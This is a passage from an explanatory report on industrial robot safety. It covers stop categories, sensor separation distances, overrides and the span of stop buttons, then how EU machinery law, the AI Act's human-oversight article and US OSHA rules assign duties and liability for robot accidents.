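An operator uses a normal stop to end a shift or change a gripper. A protective stop happens automatically when a gate opens or someone breaks a light curtain. An emergency stop is for a person who notices a danger that the sensors have missed or the other safeguards have failed to control.

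Engineers also sort stops into three categories by when the motors lose power:

| Stop category | When the power goes off | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediately | The motors cannot help to slow the arm, so it may leave its planned path |
| 1 | Once the arm has come to a controlled halt | The motors help to brake, then lose power |
| 2 | It stays on | The arm can resume quickly, but the controls must keep checking that it stays still |

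An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The *Safety Functions Table* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, lists the emergency stop as category 1 and the protective stop as category 2. The emergency stop cuts power to the tool connection at the end of the arm, while the protective stop leaves it on. A gripper that needs this power to hold a box could therefore keep its grip when someone walks through a light curtain and triggers a protective stop, but drop the box when someone presses the emergency stop button.

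The Regulation allows a category 2 stop where there is an operational reason for it, provided that the controls monitor and maintain the standstill. A person standing beside the stopped arm depends on that monitoring, because a fault could still drive the motors.

According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 robot-cell standard requires both an emergency stop and a sensor-triggered protective stop. By default, the protective stop must meet reliability grade PL d, which is stricter than the PL c set for the emergency stop. A designer can depart from these defaults after a fuller risk assessment. The difference makes sense because people may rely on the protective stop every time they open the gate, but on the emergency stop only when something else has gone wrong.

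### Which command wins

Suppose a technician presses stop at the gate just as an operator presses start at the main panel. Under section 1.2.4 of the Regulation, the stop has priority. The technician may have seen something that the operator has not, and if the technician is wrong, the operator can restart the robot a minute later.

An emergency stop button must latch, so the stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the button. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only permit a restart. The person who releases it may not know why someone else pressed it, but still has to go through the reset and start procedure. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode.

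When several people are in the cell, one of them could release the button too early. *Intended resetting*, published by the switch manufacturer IDEC, suggests that each worker put a personal padlock on the pressed button and keep the key. This prevents colleagues from releasing the button, but does not count as lockout under the US rule.

The Regulation also requires the emergency stop to be a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. An employer can't leave out a light curtain because there is an emergency stop button nearby. The button works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button. Robert Williams had nobody to stop the robot for him, and he was not found for half an hour.

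### Human reaction and sensor response

If a person takes one second to notice a danger and press the stop button, an arm moving at two metres per second travels two metres before it begins to brake. That is farther than many arms can reach.

Suppose the controls take 0.1 seconds to respond to a button or a sensor, and the arm then slows at 10 metres per second squared. Braking takes another 0.2 seconds and 0.2 metres. The total distance depends almost entirely on how long it takes to give the stop command:

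| What triggers the stop | Delay before the command | Total distance the arm travels |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain or scanner | None beyond the 0.1-second response | 0.4 m |
| Alert person with a hand on the button | 0.5 seconds | 1.4 m |
| Person who has to notice and reach for the button | 1 second | 2.4 m |
| Remote supervisor with a picture four seconds old | 5 seconds | 10.4 m |

In the last case, the arm would have changed direction several times before stopping. The table also applies only if people are watching, which is an optimistic assumption after an hour of uneventful work.

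Human reactions are more useful at the low speed of manual mode, because the arm moves only 25 centimetres during a one-second reaction time. A person can also stop a robot in time when the danger develops slowly, as when a stack leans a little further with each box.

### How far away a sensor has to be

A sensor responds faster than a person, but it still has to detect someone far enough from the danger zone for the robot to stop before they get there. ISO 13855 gives the calculation. Its 2010 edition used S = K × T + C, where C was the distance a person could reach past the sensor before it detected them. The current edition, from 2024, replaces C with two terms, as Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* sets out:

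S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

- S is the separation distance, measured from the edge of the sensor's detection zone to the danger zone. It may never be less than 100 millimetres.
- K is the speed of approach: 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm. If the higher speed gives a distance above 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with 1,600, but may not go below 500.
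- T is the time from detection until the danger has ended. It covers the response of the sensor and controls, the time the robot takes to stop, and a tolerance.
- D<sub>DS</sub> is how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before triggering it.
- Z covers other allowances, such as measurement error.

*3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers (DGUV), applies this to a robot with a camera or scanner above it. The standard mentions such sensors but does not specify how to position their detection zones, so DGUV adapted the standard's rules. In the first example, the robot stops within 0.3 seconds, and the sensor reliably detects anything at least 55 millimetres across. It can detect an upper arm but may miss a forearm, so D<sub>DS</sub> is 388 millimetres. Z is 105 millimetres, with 50 for position error and 55 because an object may have to be fully inside the zone before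 the sensor detects it.

S = 1,600 × 0.3 + 388 + 105 = 973 millimetres

The edge of the detection zone therefore has to be nearly a metre from the danger zone. DGUV repeats the calculation for two coarser sensors:

| Smallest object detected | Distance walked in 0.3 seconds | Reach past the sensor | Other allowances | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 973 mm |
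| 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,580 mm |

The 70-millimetre sensor needs almost half a metre more distance than the 55-millimetre one because a person's whole outstretched arm could get past it. The calculation leaves out the robot's movement because DGUV's danger zone already includes everywhere the robot can reach.

If a person with a stop button replaced the sensor, their one-second reaction time would add 1,600 millimetres to the distance. In the first example, the boundary would move from about 1 metre to about 2.6 metres, and that person would have to watch it all day without a lapse.

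The result is accurate only if T is. Pilz notes that a designer who measures T must use the highest of ten readings. If worn brakes later raised T from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, someone could walk another 320 millimetres before the arm stopped. OSHA suggests checking stopping performance periodically. Universal Robots has a safety function that slows the arm whenever stopping it might take longer than a set time, and says this makes the periodic check unnecessary.

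ISO excludes running, jumping and falling from the calculation. Someone running at three metres per second covers 900 millimetres in 0.3 seconds, which is 420 millimetres more than the formula allows for. The standard also doesn't cover parcels or parts that fly out of the machine.

A mobile robot's danger zone moves with it, so the current edition adds the distance the robot travels while stopping. At a steady 1.5 metres per second, with a response time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the robot stops after 0.6 seconds and 0.525 metres. In that time a person could walk 0.96 metres towards it. The sensor would have to detect them about 1.5 metres away, plus allowances for reach and measurement error.

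### Overrides short of a full stop

People can also override a robot without stopping the whole cell. Some overrides only reduce what the robot is doing. Others start a movement or remove a safeguard, and the safety control system should be able to refuse those.

| Override | What the person must know | Should the safety control system be able to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a plan | That something about it looks wrong | No |
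| Slow the robot | That the process can safely run more slowly | No, but it should limit any return to full speed |
| Take manual control | Where people are, what the arm is holding and which way it will move | Yes |
| Free a trapped person | Where the body is caught, which movement relieves it and what could fall | It should block automatic motion but never the rescue itself |
| Bypass a sensor | That the sensor is faulty, that nobody is in its area and what else protects people | Yes |

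Rejecting a plan is the easiest override because the robot has not yet moved. The remaining danger is that the task software responds to the rejection by running an alternative plan without approval. The alternative also needs approval if the first plan did.

Slowing an arm takes time as well. Universal Robots allows up to 500 milliseconds for reduced limits to take effect after an external signal, and an arm moving at two metres per second could travel almost a metre in that time. Returning to full speed is more like a start, and the rules on starting in section 1.2.3 of the Regulation also cover any significant change in operating conditions.

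A person who takes manual control while the arm is moving has to work out its position and direction as it moves, so it is safer for the robot to stop before handing over control. Once manual mode is on, the task software must not be able to keep controlling the arm. On Universal Robots' arms, the speed limit in teaching mode starts at 250 millimetres per second. The technician can raise it with a slider, but it drops back each time they press the enabling device, so a technician who pauses doesn't accidentally resume at a higher speed.

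Rescuers freeing a trapped person need different information than the person who pressed stop did. Cutting the power may lock the brakes while the arm is pressing on someone's chest. Releasing the brakes may relieve the pressure or let the arm sink further. The Regulation requires the maker's instructions to cover the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons", and *Robotics* has clauses on moving a robot without drive power. Colleagues need to practise the rescue in advance because they won't have time to look up the instructions.

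Some arms back away after hitting something. Universal Robots' arms return to where they were before the force limit was exceeded, but the ordinary controller performs this movement. The safety function only stops the arm, so an employer should not count on the retreat to free a trapped person.

### Letting people override a safety stop

Sensors sometimes stop a robot when nobody is there, for example because dust has settled on a scanner's window or torn packaging is hanging in a light curtain. A person who has looked inside the cell may know that the stop was unnecessary, and without an override, a pallet could stay stuck in the beams for hours. Forbidding every override may also lead workers to bypass the sensor secretly, so that nobody else knows the safeguard is off.

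The first argument against letting an operator override a stop is that the operator may not be able to tell what caused it. Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation requires protective devices to stay fully effective or give a stop command, so a broken sensor should stop the robot just as a detected person does. An operator who assumes the scanner is at fault may be right almost every time. Suppose a scanner stops a cell ten times a shift and a person causes one stop in 500. Over 250 shifts, an operator who bypassed the scanner would be right about 2,495 stops and would leave someone unprotected in the other five. The operator may also be standing outside the fence, in which case someone else would be hurt.

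I think an operator should be able to bypass the safeguard to recover from a stoppage, but not to keep picking parcels. If a repair takes an hour, the cell loses 1,500 picks, which is acceptable. But someone with a clear view should be able to move the stuck pallet out of the beams by holding a button, at low speed and with every other safeguard active. The bypass should end when they let go, and automatic mode should stay blocked until the sensor works again.

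Overriding a sensor differs from muting, in which the controls switch off the sensor for part of the robot's cycle, for example to let a pallet pass through a light curtain. The designer decides beforehand when muting is safe, so no operator has to judge it during the shift. *Robotics* has separate clauses for muting and overriding.

Reducing false stops also gives operators less reason to bypass the safeguard. DGUV reports that some operators keep well away from a detection zone, while others accept triggering it if little production is lost. It recommends fitting the zone closely to the danger zone, without corners that stick out into a walking path. A cone-shaped zone would probably detect people's legs more often because it is wide at the bottom. DGUV's research found that floor markings combined with warning areas helped people stay out of the detection zone.

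### Which machines one button stops

The span of control of a stop button is the set of machines that it stops. Suppose two robots share a conveyor, and the button beside the first robot stops only that robot and the conveyor. If the second robot caught someone, a colleague who pressed that button would see the conveyor halt and might think everything had stopped, while the second robot kept running. The technician in Michigan had a similar problem, since she was carrying the pendant for one robot when the robot next to it struck her.

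Section 1.2.4.4 of the Regulation requires that the stop controls on machines designed to work together can also stop all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* similarly requires stops at the company's sites to halt all robot motion and other hazardous functions in the cell, including where the cell meets other areas.

Whether an emergency stop button also stops other machines depends on the wiring. When someone presses the button on a Universal Robots arm, the controller can send a signal to other equipment, such as a conveyor, but the integrator has to connect that signal and check at the other equipment that it works. Linking every machine to every other can also cause problems. Universal Robots leaves the signal out of its connection to injection-moulding machines to avoid a stop that nobody can clear, presumably because each machine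 would keep the other stopped.

A worker can't tell by looking at an emergency stop button which machines it will stop. IDEC quotes the standard, ISO 13850, which calls for a red button on a yellow background and advises against text or symbols on either. The uniform look helps people recognise the button whatever language they read, but it also means that a button that stops one arm looks the same as one that stops the whole hall.

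The employer can put a simple map beside the button, or mark the floor in the same colour as the machines the button stops. Pressing each button during training, with everyone out of the danger zones, is better still because it shows workers what keeps moving and also tests the wiring.

If each stop button covers more machines, workers are less likely to press the wrong one, but each stop interrupts more work. In a line of six parcel cells, a two-minute stop loses 50 picks if it affects one cell and 300 if it affects all six, and a worker who expects to be blamed for losing 300 may hesitate. Even so, I would make each button stop at least as much as a frightened person would assume it does, which usually means everything inside the same fence and any conveyor running through it. If that makes false alarms expensive, the employer should accept this and make sure nobody gets into trouble for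 pressing the button.

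## What law and standards require of makers, employers and operators

Much of the information an approver needs has to pass from the robot maker to the integrator, then to the employer and finally to the operator. For example, the integrator decides which machines each emergency stop button stops, but an operator who joins the company five years later may need to know this. European machinery law mainly binds the companies at the start of this chain, while US workplace law binds the employer.

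### One hazard on its way to the operator

Suppose an emergency stop in the parcel cell cuts power to the gripper, which then drops whatever it is holding. The arm's maker knows the stop cuts power but not which gripper the integrator will choose. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a robot often isn't fully functional until an integrator has fitted its gripper, sensors and safeguards, so a hazard like this one may not exist before then.

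Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an arm that cannot yet do a specific job is partly completed machinery. The integrator is the manufacturer of the finished cell, and so is an employer that builds a cell for its own use. A warning about the gripper should reach the operator as follows:

1. The arm's maker explains in the assembly instructions that an emergency stop cuts the gripper's power.
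2. The integrator assesses how likely a box is to fall on someone and how badly it could hurt them.
3. The integrator removes the hazard if possible, for instance with a gripper that holds without power. Otherwise it adds protection, and relies on a warning only for the risk that is left.
4. The integrator describes that remaining risk in the instructions for use, with the precautions the employer must take and any training the operators need.
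5. The employer trains the operators.

The last step falls outside the Regulation, which binds those who make, import and sell machines. Other European law requires employers to inform and train workers about their equipment.

The warning can fail to reach the employer because the integrator doesn't have to hand over the full risk assessment. The integrator keeps the technical documentation available to the authorities for at least ten years, while the employer receives the instructions. If the integrator assumed boxes of up to 10 kilograms and left that out of the instructions, an employer who starts shipping 20-kilogram boxes has no reason to reconsider the gripper. The employer can avoid this by asking for the full risk assessment in the purchase contract.

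Information can also get lost between the employer and the operator. The instructions may be digital if the employer can print them and they stay online for at least ten years. A buyer who wants them on paper has to ask at the time of purchase. Each EU country decides which language its users can easily understand, so a correctly translated manual may still be unreadable to an operator who doesn't know that language. Technicians may also have to learn several programming languages, because robot makers often use their own, and OSHA warns that workers may need special training for each.

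Information about a robot's hazards is probably most often lost when the robot or its use is later changed. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that risks often come from how a company uses, rearranges or maintains a robot, rather than from the robot itself. The Machinery Regulation covers some of these changes as "substantial modifications", which are unplanned changes that create a hazard or increase a risk. But a change counts only if it also requires new guards or protective devices that affect the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Replacing the gripper with one that drops boxes might require only a new warning. The change would then not be a substantial modification, and whether anyone writes the warning would depend on the employer.

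### Which rules apply in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 | Current international standard for robots and robot cells | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Current US version, with an added part for users | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Covers machines placed on the market before 20 January 2027 | Makers, through national laws |
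| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Most of it applies from 20 January 2027 | Makers, importers and distributors |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No longer applies directly to AI in machinery | Makers of other high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | The European Commission has to write them, and they must apply by 2 August 2028 | Makers of machinery with high-risk AI |
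| OSHA rules on lockout and machine guarding | In force | US employers |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to OEM Magazine. The part for integrators grew from 72 to 223 pages. The American National Standards Institute says the standard now spells out safety function requirements that earlier editions only implied. Integrators therefore have less to work out alone, and employers can more easily check whether a supplier has met the requirements.

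The revision also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An arm that moves gently enough to touch a person safely can still injure them if the integrator fits it with a blade, so an approver cannot judge from the arm's label that the cell is safe. The standard absorbed a separate document on robots that work close to people, and added cybersecurity, since someone who changes a speed limit over the network leaves the approver with wrong information about the cell.

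The US version has three parts. The first two adopt the ISO standard, and the third covers the use of robot cells. It was published on 29 October 2025, according to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026). US and Canadian experts developed Part 3 because the ISO standards do not cover users' duties in detail. Part 3 covers operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices after installation, when the warning about the gripper is easiest to lose.

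### US employers without a robot rule

OSHA has no standards specific to the robotics industry, according to its *Robotics* page. The page still lists the 2012 edition of R15.06, with a note that such standards are not OSHA regulations. Employers must instead follow the general rules on lockout (29 CFR 1910.147) and machine guarding (1910.212). Where no specific rule applies, the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. States that run their own programmes may have stricter rules.

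Control Design lists four things OSHA needs before it can cite an employer: an applicable standard or the General Duty Clause, a violation of it, a hazard, and an employee exposed to that hazard. These are fairly easy to establish when a technician enters a cell without locking off the power, but harder when a remote supervisor approves a dangerous movement from a screen that did not show the danger. No federal rule prescribes what that screen must display, so OSHA would probably have to use the General Duty Clause and prove that the industry recognised the hazard.

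Voluntary standards can help prove this, but an OSHA presentation lists only two citations from 2020 to 2022 that referred to robot industry standards, both after deaths. In one case, a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned a worker against a guardrail. In the other, a robot struck someone working in its automated path. The presentation also lists 1,878 lockout and 1,279 machine-guarding citations for the 2021 fiscal year, across machines of all kinds. OSHA is therefore much more likely to cite an employer for a lockout violation than for a poor approval procedure.

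The law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* explains that OSHA may use its technical manual on robots as a basis for a citation under the lockout rule, the guarding rules or the General Duty Clause, even though the manual is not a rule.

A robot-specific rule does not seem close. In November 2026 NIOSH asked for comments on humanoid robots in a notice with eight questions and no proposed rules (Occupational Health & Safety, *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots*, 2026). OSHA has extended its programme of warehouse inspections for five years (Occupational Health & Safety, *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance*, 2026), but inspectors can enforce only existing rules.

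These rules do not bind the robot maker unless it is also the employer. An injured worker or a bereaved family can still sue the maker, as Robert Williams's family did.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any of these rules to describing what an approver needs. It requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the maker must enable the people assigned to oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

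- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

In the example of the bent shelf bracket, the operator could refuse the retrieval or stop the robot, which would satisfy the last two points. But she could not detect the anomaly from the floor, and a request without details would not have helped her interpret what the robot had detected. A maker that gave her only an approve button and a stop button would therefore not comply.

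The requirement on automation bias is weak because the maker only has to enable people to be aware of the bias. A paragraph in the manual might satisfy that, though even very experienced radiologists show the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law's focus on makers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. At the remote desk, for example, the maker may design a clear screen, but the employer decides whether the supervisor has five seconds or thirty to read it.

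Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional methods do not easily cover a requirement such as effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but testing whether people refuse dangerous proposals requires deliberately inserting hazards.

### How machinery left the directly applicable rules

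Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, which include lifts and toys, the high-risk rules apply directly. For those in Section B, each product's own law has to incorporate the requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

Article 1 of the amendment makes the move and limits which parts of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 14 is not among them. Under Article 3 of the amendment, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. The added requirements must reflect the "relevant requirements" in the AI Act's design rules for high-risk systems, which include Article 14, and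 in its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The word "relevant" leaves the Commission some room to decide what to carry over.

The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the Commission's text and can extend this by another two. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt the text by about 2 April 2028. Makers would need it even earlier to have time to redesign their machines.

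The list does not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The omission makes some sense because the Machinery Regulation governs makers rather than employers. But the Commission could carry over every requirement on the list without including the one on who staffs the remote desk.

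### Duplicate rules or a gap in protection

Recital 42 explains the change by citing possible overlaps between the two laws and the need for simpler rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Both laws would have covered it under the old arrangement. EUROGIP expects that makers will no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

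The AI Act had already dealt with much of this duplication. Article 43(3) requires makers of Section A products to check the AI requirements as part of the product's normal assessment, and other articles let them combine their risk and quality procedures. Recital 37 of the amendment itself describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them". The union federation industriAll Europe asked for evidence that machinery makers faced a disproportionate burden. Makers would still have had to do substantial work to reconcile two sets of definitions and requirements, so the argument that the rules should be easier to read is stronger than the argument that they required duplicate assessments.

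In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) that the change leaves workers with a gap in protection until 2028. They argue that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards. In the meantime, makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply with the Machinery Regulation, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law doesn't contain.

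This objection is only partly right about timing. The high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply to machinery, and the same amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for all Section A products, so machinery makers would have had the same wait if machinery had stayed in Section A. But on that date the AI Act's rules will begin to apply to AI in lifts even if the Commission does nothing, while nothing equivalent will apply to AI in robots until the Commission acts. Ståhl and Romani therefore have good reason to want a timetable with milestones.

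They also claim that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That goes too far, as a comparison with Article 14 shows:

| Article 14 | Nearest requirement in the Machinery Regulation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Instructions that describe remaining risks; safety functions that users can test | A duty to explain what a learned model does badly |
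| Stay aware of automation bias | Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations | Any mention of over-reliance |
| Interpret the output | Self-evolving machines must communicate planned actions comprehensibly | Help with other output, such as a confidence figure |
| Disregard or override it | It must always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine to keep it safe | A clear right for the operator to do so |
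| Stop it | Detailed rules on normal and emergency stops | Nothing important |

The Machinery Regulation may be stricter than Article 14 on automation bias. Accepting a wrong proposal out of habit is a foreseeable human error, and the maker has to prevent such errors from leading to hazardous situations. Article 14 would only require the maker to help the operator stay aware of the tendency. But "foreseeable human error" is a general phrase, so a maker could more easily overlook automation bias than if the law named it.

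AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that machinery law was not designed for all the risks of AI, such as its effects on work pace and task allocation. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to avoid a work rate set by the machine, but it has no comparable rule on task allocation.

The high-risk rules would also cover little of a robot's software, which both sides tend to overlook. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is both a safety component or the machine itself, and part of a machine that an outside body must assess before sale. industriAll Europe reports that lawmakers cut the categories needing such an assessment from 25 to six. Two of the six cover machine learning that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person.

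The amendment also excludes AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not cover a model that chooses parcels inside a cell with conventional safeguards. Article 14 would then not help the remote supervisor answer the model's requests, whether machinery was in Section A or Section B.

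### Records of what the software decided

After an accident, an injured worker wants to know why the robot moved, and the operator who approved the movement may need that information as a defence. Under Annex III, section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, software that performs a safety function in a self-evolving machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the machine must retain that data for one year after collecting it. The section also requires all machines to keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload.

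| Question after an accident | Required record |
|---|---|
| Did the learned person-detector register the worker? | Decision data, for one year |
| Had anyone uploaded new safety software? | Software log, for five years |
| Who pressed the reset button, and when? | Unclear, because the Regulation does not define "intervention" |
| Why did the task software choose that movement? | None, unless the software performs a safety function |
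| What was on the approver's screen? | None specifically |

Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record for the driver or safety representative to check. Under the Machinery Regulation, there should be a record if the system counts as self-evolving, but the Regulation does not define that term.

The driver would have no right to see the record in any case. The maker must keep both kinds of record "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine complies with Annex III, after a reasoned request from a competent national authority. A maker could read this as a ban on any other use of the data, or only as a limit on why it must keep them. Even on the second reading, this section gives neither the worker nor the operator a right to demand anything.

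The people involved may have other ways to get the data. If an authority obtains it during an investigation, national procedure determines whether they can see it. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. An uninjured operator facing dismissal or prosecution could not use the directive and would have to rely on employment or criminal procedure.

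Data protection law also lets people request personal data about themselves. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* calls this right workers' main transparency tool and warns of a proposal that would let employers refuse more requests. A recording of the worker's position might count as personal data, but the detector's alarm threshold probably would not. According to industriAll Europe, the ETUC has called for a law giving unions and workers' representatives access to relevant data about AI at work.

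The one-year limit can defeat all these routes. Suppose a detector misses a worker on 1 March 2028 and the worker sues in April 2029. If nobody asked for the data before then, the maker may lawfully have let the machine delete it. The worker's lawyer or union should therefore write to the employer and maker within days of the incident to ask them to preserve the decision data, the software log and whatever the remote desk stored.

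### When the approver could not have known

US workplace safety law allows OSHA to fine the employer, but not the employee who pressed the button. After the death at the Ajin plant, Judge Gatto upheld most of the violations against the company, even though workers and supervisors had ignored the company's rule on locks. The case supports holding an employer responsible when its staff ignore a written procedure, but the decision did not depend on what an approver could see.

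The death in Goseong raises that question. The man who pressed reset believed that his colleague had come out, and no published account suggests that the controls gave him a way to check. At the end of September 2026, the police and labour ministry were still investigating.

The Machinery Regulation gives a European maker little room to blame the approver in such a case. Thinking that a colleague has left is a foreseeable error, and the maker must provide a view of the danger zones, a start block or, failing both, a warning. An employer who later stacks pallets in front of the reset button takes away a view that the maker had provided, so responsibility shifts to the employer. A fair division would depend on who could have supplied the missing information:

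| Why the approver did not know | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|
| The reset button never had a view of the hidden corner | Integrator |
| The software detected a bent bracket but sent an ordinary request | Maker of the task software |
| The instructions described the risk, but nobody trained the approver | Employer |
| The warning was on the screen, but the queue left four seconds to read it | Employer, and the maker if the screen buried the warning |
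| The approver saw a colleague inside and pressed start anyway | Approver, and the employer if it tolerated this |

Courts will not always follow this division, and several parties can be at fault for the same accident. The case in the fourth row is likely to cause the most disputes, because a log may prove that the warning appeared without recording that twelve other robots were waiting. If the employer also recorded the length of the queue and the time spent on each answer, an investigator could judge the approver much more fairly.
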